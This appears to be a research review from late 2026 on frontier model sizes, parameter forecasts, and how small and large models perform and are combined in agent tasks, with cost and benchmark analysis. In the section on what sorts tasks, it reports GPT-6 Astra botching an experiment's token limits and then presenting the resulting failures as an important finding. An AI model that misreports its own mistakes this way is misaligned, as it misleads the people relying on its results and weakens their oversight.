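Chan and Sturgeon did confirm that, among open models of the same size, newer ones recall obscure facts no better than older ones, although they are much better at reasoning and code. So small models can catch up with larger ones in reasoning and code but still recall fewer obscure facts. This gives developers a lasting reason to build large models, though the reason is weaker for agents, which can look facts up.

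### Omdia's five per cent

The market research firm Omdia reports in *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026) that parameter counts in frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after increasing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia links the slowdown to agents, which can get better results by running tools on ordinary processors instead of using a larger model on expensive AI chips.

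The published sizes are hard to reconcile with growth of 5% a year if that rate refers to the largest models. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters in 2021, and at 5% a year it would have reached about 680 billion by 2026. Kimi K3 is four times that size. For K3 to fit the trend, the largest model in 2021 would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters.

Omdia didn't say in its announcement which models it counted or how it treated closed ones. If it averaged several leading models each year, the figure could be about right, because the decline of 2023 and 2024 would offset much of the later growth. The average since 2021 would then be a poor guide to how fast models are growing now.

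### Why newer racks allow larger models

Hardware is one reason models could grow again. Besides reading the parameters from memory, the chips that share a model have to exchange results many times for every token. These exchanges are very fast within a tightly linked group of chips but slower between groups. A model is therefore easiest to serve when it fits in the memory of one group, or at most a few groups linked in a chain.

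In 2023 a typical group was a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips and 640 billion bytes of memory. NVIDIA's GB200 rack links 72 chips and has about 14 trillion bytes. Nesov assumes that half the memory holds parameters, at half a byte each, and the other half holds the saved state of users' conversations. A group can then hold about as many parameters as it has bytes of memory. Kimi K3 would need five of the 2023 servers, but only a fifth of the space for parameters in a GB200 rack.

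A longer chain can hold a larger model, but each token has to pass through every group in turn. Suppose a group takes time *t* to read its whole memory. Reading the parameters in *n* groups takes *nt*/2. Each group also reads the conversations that have reached it, about one in *n* of the total, which adds *t*/2 over the whole chain. One pass therefore takes

$$\frac{(n+1)\,t}{2}$$

Nesov allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass, which gives 80 tokens per second if the system guesses ahead and produces three tokens in each pass. An H100 server reads its memory in 20 milliseconds, so a chain can have two servers but not three. The table applies the same rule to newer hardware, in the year when Nesov expects enough of it to be running.

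| Year | Group of chips | Memory (trillion bytes) | Longest chain | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 | 2 | 27 |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 | 4 | 83 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra rack | 110 | 4 | 442 |

These are upper limits, because they ignore network delays and computation time. They also depend on the speed target. A provider willing to serve a model slowly can exceed them, as OpenAI did if GPT-4 really had 1.8 trillion parameters.

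These limits are another reason models shrank in 2024, besides the demand for cheap and fast answers. Nesov calculates that 2024's training compute would have suited a model of about 4 trillion parameters, several times more than the servers could run at a good speed. The limits may also explain part of GPT-4.5's trouble. If it had around 7 trillion parameters, as its training compute suggests, it would have needed five of the newest eight-chip servers chained together and run at no more than 44 tokens per second. Server racks that would have suited it arrived just after its release.

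### Nesov's forecast to 2031

From 2025 onwards the racks have room to spare, so Nesov's mid-2026 forecast of model size depends mainly on training compute. Nesov first assumes that sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters, will be about 8 until 2027 and 30 from 2028, when the memory for it becomes available. Experiments on mixtures of experts suggest that sparser models should be trained on more text, and Nesov uses 120 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 8 and 240 at 30.

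The other main assumption is that a laboratory has at most 200 trillion tokens of unique training data. When the ideal amount is higher, Nesov splits the shortfall equally between repeating the data and making the model larger. For 2028, with 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the ideal number of active parameters would be

$$N=\sqrt{\frac{2\times10^{28}}{6\times240}}\approx3.7\ \text{trillion}$$

and the model would need about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times what exists. The square root of 4.5 is 2.1, so the developer makes the model 2.1 times as large and trains it on the data 2.1 times. That gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and, at a sparsity of 30, about 240 trillion in total.

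| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters (trillion) | Total parameters (trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.8 | 30 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 7.9 | 240 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 22 | 650 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 26 | 790 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 48 | 1,400 |

The jump in 2028 comes mostly from the change in sparsity. If developers kept the ratio at 8, the same method would give about 75 trillion parameters instead of 240. A ratio of 30 is plausible, since Kimi K3 already has one of 27. Nesov thinks Chinese laboratories choose such sparse models because they have less compute, but expects everyone to adopt them once memory is plentiful, since running costs depend mainly on active parameters.

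The assumptions about data are less certain. The figures for text per parameter come from much smaller experiments, and one critic cited a newer scaling law, Farseer, under which the best models at large scale would be trained on more text per parameter and so be smaller. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much usable data they have. A laboratory with 1,000 trillion good tokens, counting video and synthetic text, would have no reason to enlarge its 2028 model to make up for a shortage. The forecast also depends on laboratories continuing to buy more computing power, from about 300 megawatts for the largest training run of 2026 to 3,000 megawatts for the largest of 2028.

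Nesov's forecasts for 2027 to 2031 are not yet due, and the one for 2026 can't be checked until a developer publishes the size of a model like Mythos 5. Nesov cautions that a sudden advance in methods could make all of these forecasts irrelevant.

Even if the forecasts prove right, these models might not handle most of an agent's calls. Nesov estimates that the 240-trillion-parameter model might cost $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, more than three times the price of Mythos 5. Few companies would pay that much for simple tasks such as reading search results.

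### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well each model predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen by 17% a year since.

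Larger models may have caused some of this fall, but probably not all of it. In DeepMind's loss formula, with the constants from the replication *Chinchilla Scaling*, a dense model with one trillion parameters has a loss only about 0.03 higher than an infinitely large model trained on the same data. That gap is a fifth of the new yearly fall. The formula describes general text and much smaller models, so this is only a rough check on a record about code, but it suggests that better data or better training methods caused much of the fall.

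In a reply in *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026, which Brockman described as two years of research coming together. The company then had unused ideas and far more chips than its last successful large run had needed, so several quick improvements were to be expected. gw doesn't claim to have proved this. If it is right, the fast fall is partly due to a backlog of improvements and may not last.

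The timing fits the recall tests. Li's revised estimates put GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, at more than four times the size of GPT-5.4. Because recall depends heavily on the number of parameters, these estimates are better evidence of growth than the loss record, despite their wide error ranges.

The record also covers only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows a falling curve for Anthropic's models too. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability after reinforcement learning, which is how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many tasks.

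### Erdil's two forecasts

In December 2024, Ege Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. The leading models at the time were probably several times smaller than GPT-4.

The next generation of models arrived in 2025. The baseline for comparing their sizes is GPT-4, which Erdil estimated at 1.8 trillion parameters.

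| Model | Li, first version | Li, revised | Other figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3 (Thompson's guess) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.85 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 3.0 | none |
| Grok-4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3 (stated by xAI) |

In each version of Li's paper, three of the four models are estimated to be larger than GPT-4, though not the same three. In the revised version, the 90% range for every model includes the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4. Li's method gives a much lower figure for GPT-4 itself, about 620 billion on the revised line, and the estimates for all four models are above that.

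But Nesov thinks OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 were probably built on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which Erdil estimated at 200 billion parameters. If GPT-5 was also built on it, GPT-5 was far smaller than GPT-4. Grok-4 is the only one of the four models whose developer has stated its size. Erdil's first forecast looks more likely right than wrong, but it can't be scored until other developers disclose their models' sizes.

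The second forecast is not due until 2028, counting three years from the middle of 2025. If Grok-4's 3 trillion parameters are the starting point, Erdil's forecast fails once leading models reach 30 trillion. The largest size a developer has stated so far is 6 trillion, for Grok-5. Nesov expects 30 trillion in 2027 and 240 trillion in 2028. If leading models follow that path, Erdil will be wrong by a wide margin.

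## 2026: which agent tasks small models can do

As the largest models grew, researchers began to test how much of an agent's work small models could already do. NVIDIA's position paper had only estimated that small models could take over 40 to 70% of the calls in three agents. The most detailed test, *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026), gave 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 the same 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty.

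### Six levels

Every task uses a small invented database and the same eight tools, for actions such as looking up a record, comparing two records or submitting a decision. A run passes only if the final answer is right and the model reached it properly. A run fails if the model invents a tool, repeats the same call or stops without an answer.

The open models had 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. The study covers 16,542 runs, including some follow-up experiments. The best open model overall was Google's Gemma 4 26B. It is above the usual size limit for a small model, but it is a mixture of experts with only about 4 billion active parameters. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.

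| Level | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference in points (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80.0% | +20.0 (+8.9 to +33.3) |
| One tool call | 2 | 100% | 97.8% | +2.2 (0 to +6.7) |
| Two calls in sequence | 4 | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24.4 to +6.7) |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 6 | 53.3% | 51.1% | +2.2 (−13.3 to +17.8) |
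| Combining sources that conflict | 8 | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20.0 to +15.6) |
| Long planning under constraints | 10 | 0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) |
| All tasks | | 60.0% | 59.6% | +0.4 (−5.1 to +5.8) |

The averages are almost equal because Gemma's 20-point lead on the easiest level cancels its losses on harder ones. That lead comes from a single task, summarising an incident report. GPT-5 failed all nine runs of it because it paraphrased the report in technical terms that weren't on the scoring program's keyword list. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't blame the scoring, because other models passed. But using an unexpected synonym is a minor fault, and if those nine runs had counted as passes, GPT-5 would have led by about three points overall.

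GPT-5 passed five of its 49 long-planning runs (10.2%), which is far too unreliable to use. Gemma passed none, but another small model, Ministral 3 8B, passed 16% of its runs. The uncertainty ranges for Ministral and GPT-5 overlap, so neither is clearly better.

The results for the three middle levels are inconclusive. Before running the test, Karmakar and Chatterjee decided to call two models equivalent only if the whole range of plausible differences lay within 10 points either way. For two calls in sequence, the range ran from Gemma being 24 points worse than GPT-5 to 7 points better. Each comparison has only 45 pairs of runs, from five tasks in three wordings with three attempts each. Halving the range would take about four times as many runs, and new tasks would help more than further attempts at the same five.

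A developer may care less about matching GPT-5 than about reliability, so Karmakar and Chatterjee also looked for the smallest open model whose entire 95% range was above a target. The smallest model to meet a target of 80% had 4 billion parameters for following instructions and 3 billion for making one tool call. For two calls in sequence, no open model met 80%, but a 2-billion-parameter model met 70%. No open model met 60% on the three hardest levels.

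GPT-5 was also nine months old by then and no longer a leading model. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview much stronger than earlier models at long cybersecurity tasks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *AgentFloor* compares open models with GPT-5, so the gap in long planning between open models and the best models of May 2026 was probably wider than it reports.

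### The cost of a success

GPT-5 cost 3.27 cents per passed task. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran Gemma on a Mac, which they valued at 50 cents an hour. A run took 9.6 seconds and 60% of runs passed, so a success cost

$$\frac{\$0.50}{3600\ \text{s}}\times\frac{9.6\ \text{s}}{0.60}\approx\$0.0022$$

or about a fifteenth as much as with GPT-5. Ministral 3 8B passed 55.2% of its runs at about a thirty-third of GPT-5's cost.

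On a chip rented at $2.50 an hour, Gemma's cost rises to 1.1 cents, a third of GPT-5's. This figure appears to combine the rental price with the Mac's running time. A data-centre chip would probably finish sooner and could serve many requests at once, so the real cost could be lower. But both figures assume the machine is never idle.

### Fixes that help one model

Gemma and GPT-5 failed at long planning tasks in different ways. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and invented tools in 36%. GPT-5 never invented a tool. In 39% of its runs it made some successful calls but stopped before finishing, and in another 24% it made a plan but carried out little of it.

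Fixes rarely carried over from one model to another. On one planning task, Ministral 3 8B found the right answer but never submitted it. Adding a sentence that told it to call the submission tool raised its score from zero to five out of five. The same sentence did not help four other models, including GPT-5. Doubling GPT-5's step limit helped on only one task.

The most obvious remedy, telling the model to plan, then act, then submit, made all four tested models worse. Ministral, which lost 33 points, followed the instruction not to use tools while planning and wrote a careful plan, but then answered without using any tools.

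Software designed for small models can improve their results. In *EFFGEN*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) shortened prompts by 57% on average and split long sentences, which raised success by 11.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4% for one with 32 billion. Their system also estimates how complex a request is and decides whether to divide it among several agents. This raised success by 3.6% for the smaller model and 7.9% for the larger one. The argument that agents make work easy by breaking it into steps may therefore apply least to the smallest models, which have the most trouble following those steps.

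### Small models in a real home

In October 2026, Kasnesis and colleagues reported tests of a home-automation system that runs in a real household and office. They wrote 280 test cases covering the system's five kinds of call and gave them to nine models. Seven ran locally, and the other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were paid. The table shows four of the nine, including Gemma 4 E4B, which has about 4 billion parameters.

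| Call | Cases | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting requests | 36 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Classifying home-control actions | 28 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Turning requests into device commands | 116 | 81.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Planning an automation | 50 | 50.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Writing code for it | 50 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100% |

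The 4-billion-parameter model classified requests as well as Sonnet, but it failed half the planning cases. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma was close to Sonnet on everything except code.

To find out which gaps were more than luck, Kasnesis and colleagues looked only at the cases where one model succeeded and the other failed. If two models are equally good, each such case is as likely to favour one as the other, so the chance that all *n* of them favour the same model is

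$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Gemma 26B and Sonnet differed on ten code generation cases, and Sonnet won all ten. If the models were equally good, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 0.2%. Sonnet also won all five device command cases on which they differed, which would have a probability of 6%. Five cases are too few for any result to meet the usual 5% threshold, and Sonnet may well be better at device commands too.

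Gemma wrote ordinary Python well but lost most of its coding points on functions specific to this system, such as one that collects recent sensor readings. The prompt explained these functions and gave correct and incorrect examples.

Some of the smaller models had a more worrying problem with device commands. In 39 of the 116 cases, the user asked for a device that the building didn't have, so the right response was to do nothing. Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2 billion parameters, sent a command anyway in 87% of those cases. Qwen3.5 0.8B got all 39 right, but only because it never sent a command in any case. Qwen3.5 4B did nothing for 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out.

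Restricting the models to devices that exist wouldn't solve this. Of the 70 commands that models sent in response to impossible requests, 53 named a real device, but not the one the user wanted.

### Failures that appeared only in use

Kasnesis and colleagues then made 46 requests to the running system in one building, and a person judged whether each had worked. They tried three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Immediate requests | Automations | Total | Spending on paid models |
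| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet for every call | 25 of 26 | 15 of 20 | 40 of 46 | $2.47 |
| Sonnet for planning and code only | 24 of 26 | 15 of 20 | 39 of 46 | $0.70 |
| Local models only | 24 of 26 | 12 of 20 | 36 of 46 | $0 |

Using Sonnet only for planning and code cut spending by 72%, with one fewer successful request. This small loss on immediate requests matched the prediction from the earlier tests. But the sample was small, the only judge knew which arrangement was running, and an NVIDIA grant supported the research.

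Some failures appeared only in the running system. The models wrote correct code for two automations that counted or averaged sensor readings, but both always reported zero because the system's own function returned an empty list. Another automation was meant to use a language model to write a summary. It couldn't connect to one, so it produced a list of statistics instead and didn't report a problem.

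Sonnet also made mistakes that the local models avoided. It treated a request to turn off the living-room lights in two minutes as conversation and did nothing. Asked to turn on the living-room lights when that room's door opened, it switched on every light in the house, while the local models replied that the room had no door sensor.

Several requests never reached the code-writing step because the system already had an automation for them. Code-writing made up nearly a fifth of the cases in the offline test, which probably overstates how often this household needs a large model.

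### Training a small model to choose tools

An agent may have access to more than ten thousand tools, too many to describe in one prompt. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained small models to choose among them. The model first breaks a request into steps. A simple search program then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the same model picks one.

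They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. A plan earned a high reward if its steps led the search program to the right tools. If a request needs *N* tools and the model writes *n* steps, of which *m* each lead to a different correct tool, the reward combines

$$P=\frac{m}{n},\qquad R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\rho_i},\qquad \text{reward}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

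where ρ<sub>*i*</sub> is the correct tool's position in the search results. Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three steps. One step puts the right tool first in the results, another puts the right tool second, and the third finds nothing useful. Then *P* is 0.67, *R* is 0.75 and the reward is 0.71. The model can raise it by dropping the useless step or describing the second one better.

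On 2,124 test requests from ToolBench, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20.5% to 41.5%. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 37.6%. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters, reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods.

Maverick is a weak baseline, though. Meta released it in April 2025, so it was a year and a half old and far from the frontier. Unlike the small models, it was not trained for this task. Maverick also generated their worked examples and helped filter the answer key, and success required exactly the tools in that key. So some of the small models' gain may come from learning the key's standard for which tools are necessary.

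The result is still stronger than earlier ones on ToolBench, because Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained models on four unfamiliar sets of tools. The 8-billion-parameter model beat Maverick on three of them but lost by 72.8% to 80.6% on TaskBench, where requests from new fields need several tools each. The small model had learned to match a description to a tool, but the larger one was still better at planning in a new field.

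Moore (2026) points out in *Small AI Models Can Outperform Much Larger Models* that the study measured only the choice of tools, not cost or whether an agent could then complete the task. Even the best small model did not get the full set of tools right for most requests, so an agent would need some way to notice its mistakes and recover.

### The invoice test

In some tests, the most expensive models performed worst. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), by Rui Yang Teo, describes a system that investigates errors in supplier invoices. Teo and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The premium combination resolved 91% without human help, a budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them.

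Every failure was in spotting duplicates, where the model had to weigh five competing rules. According to Teo, the premium model hesitated over borderline matches that the cheaper ones flagged. Hesitating could be safer in other settings, since passing a doubtful invoice to a person does less harm than wrongly rejecting it.

The difference could also be luck. The premium combination failed on four invoices that the mid-priced one resolved, and if the two were equally good, there would be a 12.5% chance of all four going the same way. Teo acknowledges that 44 invoices is a small sample. The article also doesn't name the models or give their sizes, so it is evidence about price and only weak evidence about small models.

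The fourth combination kept the premium model for reasoning but used a cheaper one to read the documents. It needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the premium model had to clean up messy text before it could start reasoning. Using a cheaper model for one step can therefore increase the total computation if another model has to repair its output.

### What only the newest large models have done

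The tasks described so far take minutes at most. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, editing a video or building a web application. Scale, one of the index's two developers, reports that professionals took a median of about 11.5 hours per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each AI result with the professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

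The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Import AI (2026), a newsletter, was reporting 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The newest model could do many projects that its predecessors couldn't, but it still failed about five out of six.

Progress was faster in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December the institute reported results on its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest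 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions may not behave this way.

The same generation of models did less well at research work. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its employees do (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on Epoch AI's marking scheme. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because they may have earned the easier points. Someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work the models produced.

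The models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch AI had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. But when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in the house style, it included far too much information.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index.

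None of these results isolates the effect of size. GPT-6 Astra had more training compute than GPT-5.6 Sol and probably different training methods, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of either. Models may also use very different amounts of computation on a task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. A larger model, better training or both could explain that gain, but extra running time can't, since GPT-6 Astra took less time.

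The tool-selection study has the same problem in reverse, because its small models had special training and its large one didn't. A fair test would train a small and a large model in the same way and give them equal budgets, which outsiders can't do with closed models.

### What sorts the tasks

Longer tasks are harder because errors compound, but the million-move puzzle showed that length alone doesn't rule out a small model if each call contains all the information the model needs. The later levels of *AgentFloor* add both steps and things to keep track of, so the scores can't show which of the two causes the failures.

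The invoice test suggests that the number of constraints has its own effect. Checking for a duplicate is a single decision, but it involves applying five rules at once, and this check caused every failure. Developers can sometimes reduce the load on the model by having ordinary code check the simple rules, such as whether two invoice numbers match, and sending the model only the doubtful cases.

Small models have more trouble with unfamiliar tasks because they have less general knowledge to fall back on. Gemma 26B wrote good Python but struggled with functions it had probably never seen in training. Special training can make a task familiar, but Zhou and colleagues needed 21,361 requests to do this, so a large model is still the better choice for unusual work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly recommends the more expensive of two large models, Fable 5.2, for difficult,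 complex or long tasks, but sees little advantage over Opus 5.5 for everyday ones.

How reliable a model must be for a task depends on whether anyone can detect its mistakes. If a program can check the answer and a failed attempt does no harm, a small model that is right 70% of the time can try again. Unlocking the wrong door is much harder to undo. An automation that always reports zero may run for weeks before anyone notices.

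Large models also make mistakes that are hard to detect. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

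## 2026: agents that combine large and small models

Kasnesis and colleagues could assign a model to each call in advance because their home-automation agent makes only five kinds of call. A coding or research agent is less predictable, since its next step depends on what the last one found. A separate router or cascade, or one of the models doing the work, therefore has to choose the model while the agent is running.

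### Routers and cascades

A router chooses which model to use before any model has answered. In the simplest kind, a developer writes rules, such as sending planning to a frontier model and data extraction to a small one. These rules are quick to change and often capture a large share of the possible savings, according to Splunk's *How to Reduce Agent Cost by Model Routing*.

A learned router uses a small classifier instead. RouteLLM, an early example from 2024, learned from human comparisons of two models' answers. For each request, it estimates the probability that the large model would give the better answer and calls that model only if the probability is above a threshold. The operator can lower the threshold to get better answers or raise it to save money.

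The router OpenAI built into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025 was the first with a mass audience. It sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either, so this may not have been a choice between a small model and a large one.

Agent tasks are hard to route because nobody knows beforehand how much work they will take. Bai and colleagues ranked 500 software bugs by how many tokens agents used on them and by experts' estimates of how long a person would need. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.32. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, with correlations of at most 0.39, and usually guessed too low. A router has to make a similar guess, usually with less information, though it is estimating difficulty rather than token use.

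A cascade avoids that guess because a scorer checks the small model's actual answer and passes the request to the large model only if the answer fails. FrugalGPT, a 2023 system from Stanford, popularised the method. Splunk reports that it matched GPT-4's quality at up to 98% lower cost, though that is its best benchmark result, not a typical one.

Suppose a small call costs 1 unit, a large call costs 20, and the scorer accepts 60% of the small model's answers. Every request pays for the small call, and 40% of them also pay for the large one:

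$$1+0.4\times20=9$$

The average cost is 9 instead of 20. But if 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, then 3% of all tasks fail without anyone noticing. A stricter scorer might accept only 40% of the answers, with 2% of those wrong. Unnoticed failures would fall to 0.8%, but the cost would rise to 13.

A perfect router that identified the same 60% of requests in advance would cost 8.6, so the wasted calls to the small model add very little. The scorer's mistakes matter much more, especially in an agent. An agent that used the original cascade for each of 50 calls would finish without an unnoticed error only 22% of the time, assuming the errors were independent.

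### Switching models in the middle of a task

Routers and cascades work best when each request is independent, but an agent resends its whole conversation with every call and relies on cached input to limit cost. A model converts its prompt into an internal state before writing anything. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, explains that the provider saves this state and reads it back at a fraction of the price if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Only the model that produced the saved state can use it. After a switch, the new model must process the entire conversation at full price, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* warns.

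*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.1 Sol as $2 per million tokens of fresh input and 10 cents per million tokens of cached input. At those prices, Sol can reread an agent's 100,000-token conversation from the cache for 1 cent. In OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, costs a fifth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent switched from GPT-6.1 Sol to a model that was cheaper by the same ratio, the new model would have to read the whole conversation as fresh input. That would cost 4 cents, four times as much as staying with Sol.

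Each later step with the cheaper model costs only 0.2 cents, so that model has to take at least five steps in a row before the switch saves money on input. Switching back is cheap only if Sol's saved state still exists. Anthropic stores a model's state for five minutes by default, and after that the model has to process the conversation again at 1.25 times the normal input price.

LiteLLM, which develops routing software, disputes that this makes routing a bad deal. Its *Prompt Caching* reports that routing with caching cost 37% less than caching with one fixed model in 95 real agent sessions with 8,174 calls, and 69% less in a simulation of general chat. Routing therefore seems to save money in agents too, though less than in chat. But LiteLLM has an interest in the result, and a comparison of costs can't show whether the cheaper answers were as good.

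Martin suggests changing models when the saved state is about to be lost anyway, for example when the agent replaces a long history with a summary. A developer can also keep a strong model and have it reason less. On CursorBench, a coding test, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, partly because its cached input was cheaper. Comparing a mixed system only with a large model at high effort may therefore overstate the small model's savings.

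### A large lead with small helpers

Delegation avoids most of the extra processing involved in switching models, because the helper doesn't read the lead model's conversation. The lead writes a short brief, such as a request to find the code that loads modules. The surrounding program starts a helper with an empty context, and the helper searches and reads in its own loop. Only its final report goes back into the lead's conversation.

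Suppose a search turns up 60,000 tokens of code and the lead has 100 steps still to go. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, it would cost 12 cents for the lead to read the code and another 60 cents to keep it in context for the remaining steps. Reading a 200-token report instead, and keeping that in context, would cost less than a cent.

Gu and Lin, at the University of Waterloo, built Delegent to test how small a helper model can be. It runs on Claude Code and sends calls from the main loop to a large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and calls from the subagents to a small one. Gu and Lin tried two small models, neither of which they trained for the job. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and needs a workstation chip, while MiniCPM5-2B has 2 billion and fits on a laptop.

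In coding tasks, the helpers looked for the relevant code, reproduced bugs and ran tests, while the lead wrote the patch. In search tasks, the helpers searched a collection of documents and returned an answer with quotations, which the program then looked up in the cited documents. The table gives the results with the 27-billion-parameter helper. Costs are percentages of the large model's cost without small helpers.

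| Tasks | Solved without small helper | Solved with it | Cost of the lead | Cost including the helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 mostly short bugs) | 46 | 46 | 44% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 harder tasks) | 63 | 63 | 37% | 43% |
| DeepSWE (50 long tasks) | 29 | 29 | 33% | 38% |
| Search (694 questions) | 663 | 663 | 41% | not calculated |

Gu and Lin's main figures are savings of 67% on long coding tasks and 59% on search. Both exclude the cost of the helper, on the grounds that users can run it on their own hardware. Including the helper at the price a provider charges for the same model lowers the saving from 67% to 62% on long coding tasks and from 56% to 43% on short ones. The omission could matter more for search, where the helper averaged 194 calls per question and the lead made four.

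With the 2-billion-parameter helper, the lead model's cost on DeepSWE fell by 66%, and the agent solved 30 tasks. No provider sells access to the helper, so Gu and Lin give no total cost.

Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss of performance on any one benchmark. The combined result is more convincing, since the agent solved 138 of the 175 coding tasks both with and without the larger helper. But with delegation, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and short tasks took about twice as long.

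The saving depends on how much searching and testing the lead would otherwise do. On coding tasks that took fewer than 25 calls without small helpers, the lead's cost with helpers fell only to about 60% of what it was without them, and on 11% of those tasks it rose. On tasks of more than 200 calls, it fell to about a quarter. The saving was much smaller with Claude Opus 5.5 as the lead, where the cost fell to 69%, because Opus plans before it acts. Without small helpers, it took 18 turns per DeepSWE task, compared with 84 for Sol.

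### The short instruction

Claude Code already uses subagents by default and runs them on the large model. Before Gu and Lin's changes, subagents accounted for 53% of Sol's cost on DeepSWE. Delegent runs them on a different model and gives the lead agent a short instruction.

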